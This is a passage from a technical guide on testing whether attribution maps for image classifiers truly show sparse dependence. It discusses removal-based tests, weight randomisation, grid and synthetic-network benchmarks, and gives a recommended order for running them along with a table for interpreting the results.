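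In the left-or-right task with equally common classes, the visible pixels add 0 bits of information about the class and the mask adds 1 bit. The correction is 0 because a black patch makes the mask obvious. The altered image still contains the 1 bit needed to identify the class, even though the mask made from the map removed the object perfectly.

Rong and colleagues make the mask harder to recognise by filling the removed pixels with values interpolated from nearby pixels, plus noise. Their test, ROAD, skips the retraining, which cuts computing time by up to 99%. But the SEAMS experiments showed that interpolation can reconstruct much of an image from scattered pixels. A scattered map may do badly on deletion because the filling restores what the test removed.

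Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured how much the shape of the removed area matters. On photographs of 200 bird species, they removed half of each image at random, without using any information from a network, and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle.

Blurring attribution maps before running the tests lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD, even though blurring can't add information about the model. Grad-CAM was less affected on ROAR, where its results were inconclusive. Smoothing also helped in the *Fine-Grained* experiments on CIFAR-10, where it brought one method's ROAR results level with those of the best methods.

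When we compare a compact map with a scattered one, we should test each against a random removal order with a similar shape. For a map with a few large blobs, random blobs of the same size are a fairer comparison than random pixels. Against random pixels, the map may score better only because its order removes whole areas.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the attribution map changes. If the network had learned to rely on a few regions, the map should change. If it stays equally concentrated in the same places, its pattern comes from the method, the image or the network's architecture.

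The earlier image has fifteen black regions and one white one. If the score is a weighted sum of the regions' brightness, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives all the attribution to the white region whatever the weights are, as long as that region's weight isn't zero. Randomising the weights therefore leaves the Gini index at 0.94.

Correlation, the usual way to compare two maps, can miss sparsity that they share. In Sundararajan and Taly's MNIST experiment, the signed maps of the trained and randomised networks were uncorrelated, yet they had zeros at the same black pixels. We should also compare the maps' Gini indices and measure how much the regions with the largest absolute attributions overlap.

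SSplain, which Sunger and colleagues designed for retinal images, also passes this check, since its maps change when the network changes. But the maps' overall sparsity can't be evidence about the network, because SSplain allows nonzero scores only on blood vessels, and in the main setting on at most half of the vessel pixels. If vessels cover 10% of an image, at least 95% of the map must be zero, so its Gini index is at least 0.95 for any network, trained or random. Sunger and colleagues chose this restriction because doctors diagnose the disease from the vessels, and it makes the maps easier to read.

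A pattern that remains in the map after the network's weights are randomised may still be correct. Random convolutional filters respond to edges, so the random network's score may depend on edges, and the trained network may use the same ones. The test shows only that we can't credit the pattern to training. A changed map doesn't prove that the method is accurate either, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also produce a different map.

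The size of the scores can also distort a comparison between networks. If a random network's output varies by only 0.01, a lasso with a penalty of 0.1 will return a blank map. Dividing each network's scores by their standard deviation before fitting makes the comparison fairer.

### Networks with a known answer

The tests so far have no correct map to compare against. One way to approximate one is to place four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and make a map for one class. Most of the attribution should fall in that class's quarter, where a uniform map would put 25%.

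Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, did this with 12,500 grids. They also tested a filter called VAR, which compares the maps for several classes at each pixel and sets a pixel to zero unless it favours the target class. The table shows the share of attribution in the correct quarter for ResNet-50, and scores on an insertion test for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Each cell gives the value without VAR and then with it, and higher is better:

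| Method | Correct quarter | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.52 |
| Input × gradient | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.51 |

VAR made the maps much more concentrated in the correct quarter of the grid, but insertion scores barely improved for ResNet-50 and mostly fell for the transformer. The grid test also gave VAR an advantage, because Walter and colleagues told it which four classes were in the grid. On ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset, VAR raised the share of attribution on the target object only from 0.15 to 0.22 for guided backpropagation and from 0.15 to 0.18 for Grad-CAM.

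An ordinary classifier processes the whole grid, so it may use more than the correct quarter. For example, a cat in one corner may lower its score for "dog". In 2022, Rao and colleagues removed this uncertainty in a setting called DiFull by connecting each class output to only one part of the grid, so that any attribution elsewhere is a mistake. Grad-CAM can make this mistake because it applies a single weight to each whole feature map, including the parts disconnected from the output.

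Shah and colleagues' 2021 dataset, BlockMNIST, controls the task instead of the network's connections. Each image contains a block with a digit and a block with no information about the class, in random order. They found that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks often highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks mainly highlighted the digit. The uninformative block can't help a network classify the image, but a trained network may still respond to changes in it, which DiFull rules out by construction.

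FunnyBirds (Hesse et al., 2023) is a dataset of computer-generated cartoon birds. Researchers can remove a beak or a wing, render the image again without leaving a hole, and compare the part's attribution with the change in the network's output. The birds are much simpler than photographs, so a method that works on them may still fail on fur, shadows or cluttered backgrounds.

Most of these tests reward a map for being dark in the right places. We also need a network for which the correct map is bright everywhere. We can build one by cutting an image into sixteen tiles, running the same small classifier g on each tile separately, and averaging the results:

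f(x) = (1/16) · [g(tile 1) + g(tile 2) + … + g(tile 16)]

If all sixteen tiles contain the same small photograph, each contributes the same amount. A sound method must therefore return sixteen equal attributions, which have a Gini index of 0. If the method gives an index of 0.7 here, the same index for a real network isn't evidence of sparse dependence.

Suppose 16 tiles each raise the score by 0.25, for a total of 4. A lasso with a penalty of 0.15 removes every effect smaller than 0.3, so it would return a blank map. With a limited number of masks, sampling noise might push the estimated effects of a few tiles above 0.3, and the map would look sparse even though the network uses every tile equally.

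To test for the opposite error, a second version of the network connects only two tiles to the output, so the map should have two bright tiles and fourteen dark ones. Another useful test is a network whose regions interact, such as one that returns the smallest of its sixteen tile scores. Integrated gradients can pass the averaging test and still assign all the credit to one tile in this network. The synthetic scenes that Danese and colleagues used for WaFR showed a similar contrast between a model that averaged its evidence and one that needed a single copy.

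### In what order to run the tests

The tests that can disqualify a method should come first, since there's little point in examining a map if the method makes every map sparse:

1. Run the method, with its exact settings, on the tile networks that use every region and only two regions.
2. Randomise the real network's weights and compare the concentration and location of the attributions.
3. Vary the baseline, penalty, region size and seed, and find which dark regions stay dark.
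4. Compare sparse and dense surrogates on new masks, including masks that hide the whole background.
5. Replace all the low-scoring regions with real content, using a margin chosen in advance. Then replace the high-scoring regions instead.
6. Run deletion and insertion against random orders of a similar shape if the ranking matters.

The tile networks need testing only once for each combination of method and settings, while most of the later steps need repeating for each image. If there's time for only one test on an image, replacing the low-scoring regions is the best choice, because it comes closest to the definition of sparse dependence. ROAR takes the most computation and is useful mainly for learning where a dataset contains information about its classes.

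| Results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The map is also concentrated for the tile network that uses every region equally | The method creates sparsity by itself, so its maps can't support a claim about the model |
| The map stays equally concentrated in the same places with random weights | The pattern comes from the method, the image or the architecture, and isn't evidence of what the network learned |
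| The dark regions change with the baseline | Their low scores depend on the comparison and don't show that the model ignores them |
| The number of zeros follows the penalty, and the dense surrogate does better when the whole background is hidden | The penalty removed many small contributions that add up |
| Different seeds highlight different regions, and the score falls only when all of them are replaced | The evidence is redundant, and each map shows only part of it |
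| The map beats random orders, but its Gini index changes greatly with the settings | The ranking is useful, but the degree of concentration isn't evidence about the model |
| The score stays inside the margin with photographs of the same class but not with others | The model responds to the content of the background, so its dependence isn't sparse |
| The score leaves the margin with both kinds of photograph | The background may matter, or the altered images may confuse the network |
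| The map is stable, nearly all background replacements stay inside the margin, and replacing the bright regions lowers the score | The model has sparse dependence for this image and this range of replacements |
| Nearly all background replacements stay inside the margin, but so do replacements of the bright regions | A few regions are enough, but other regions carry the same evidence |
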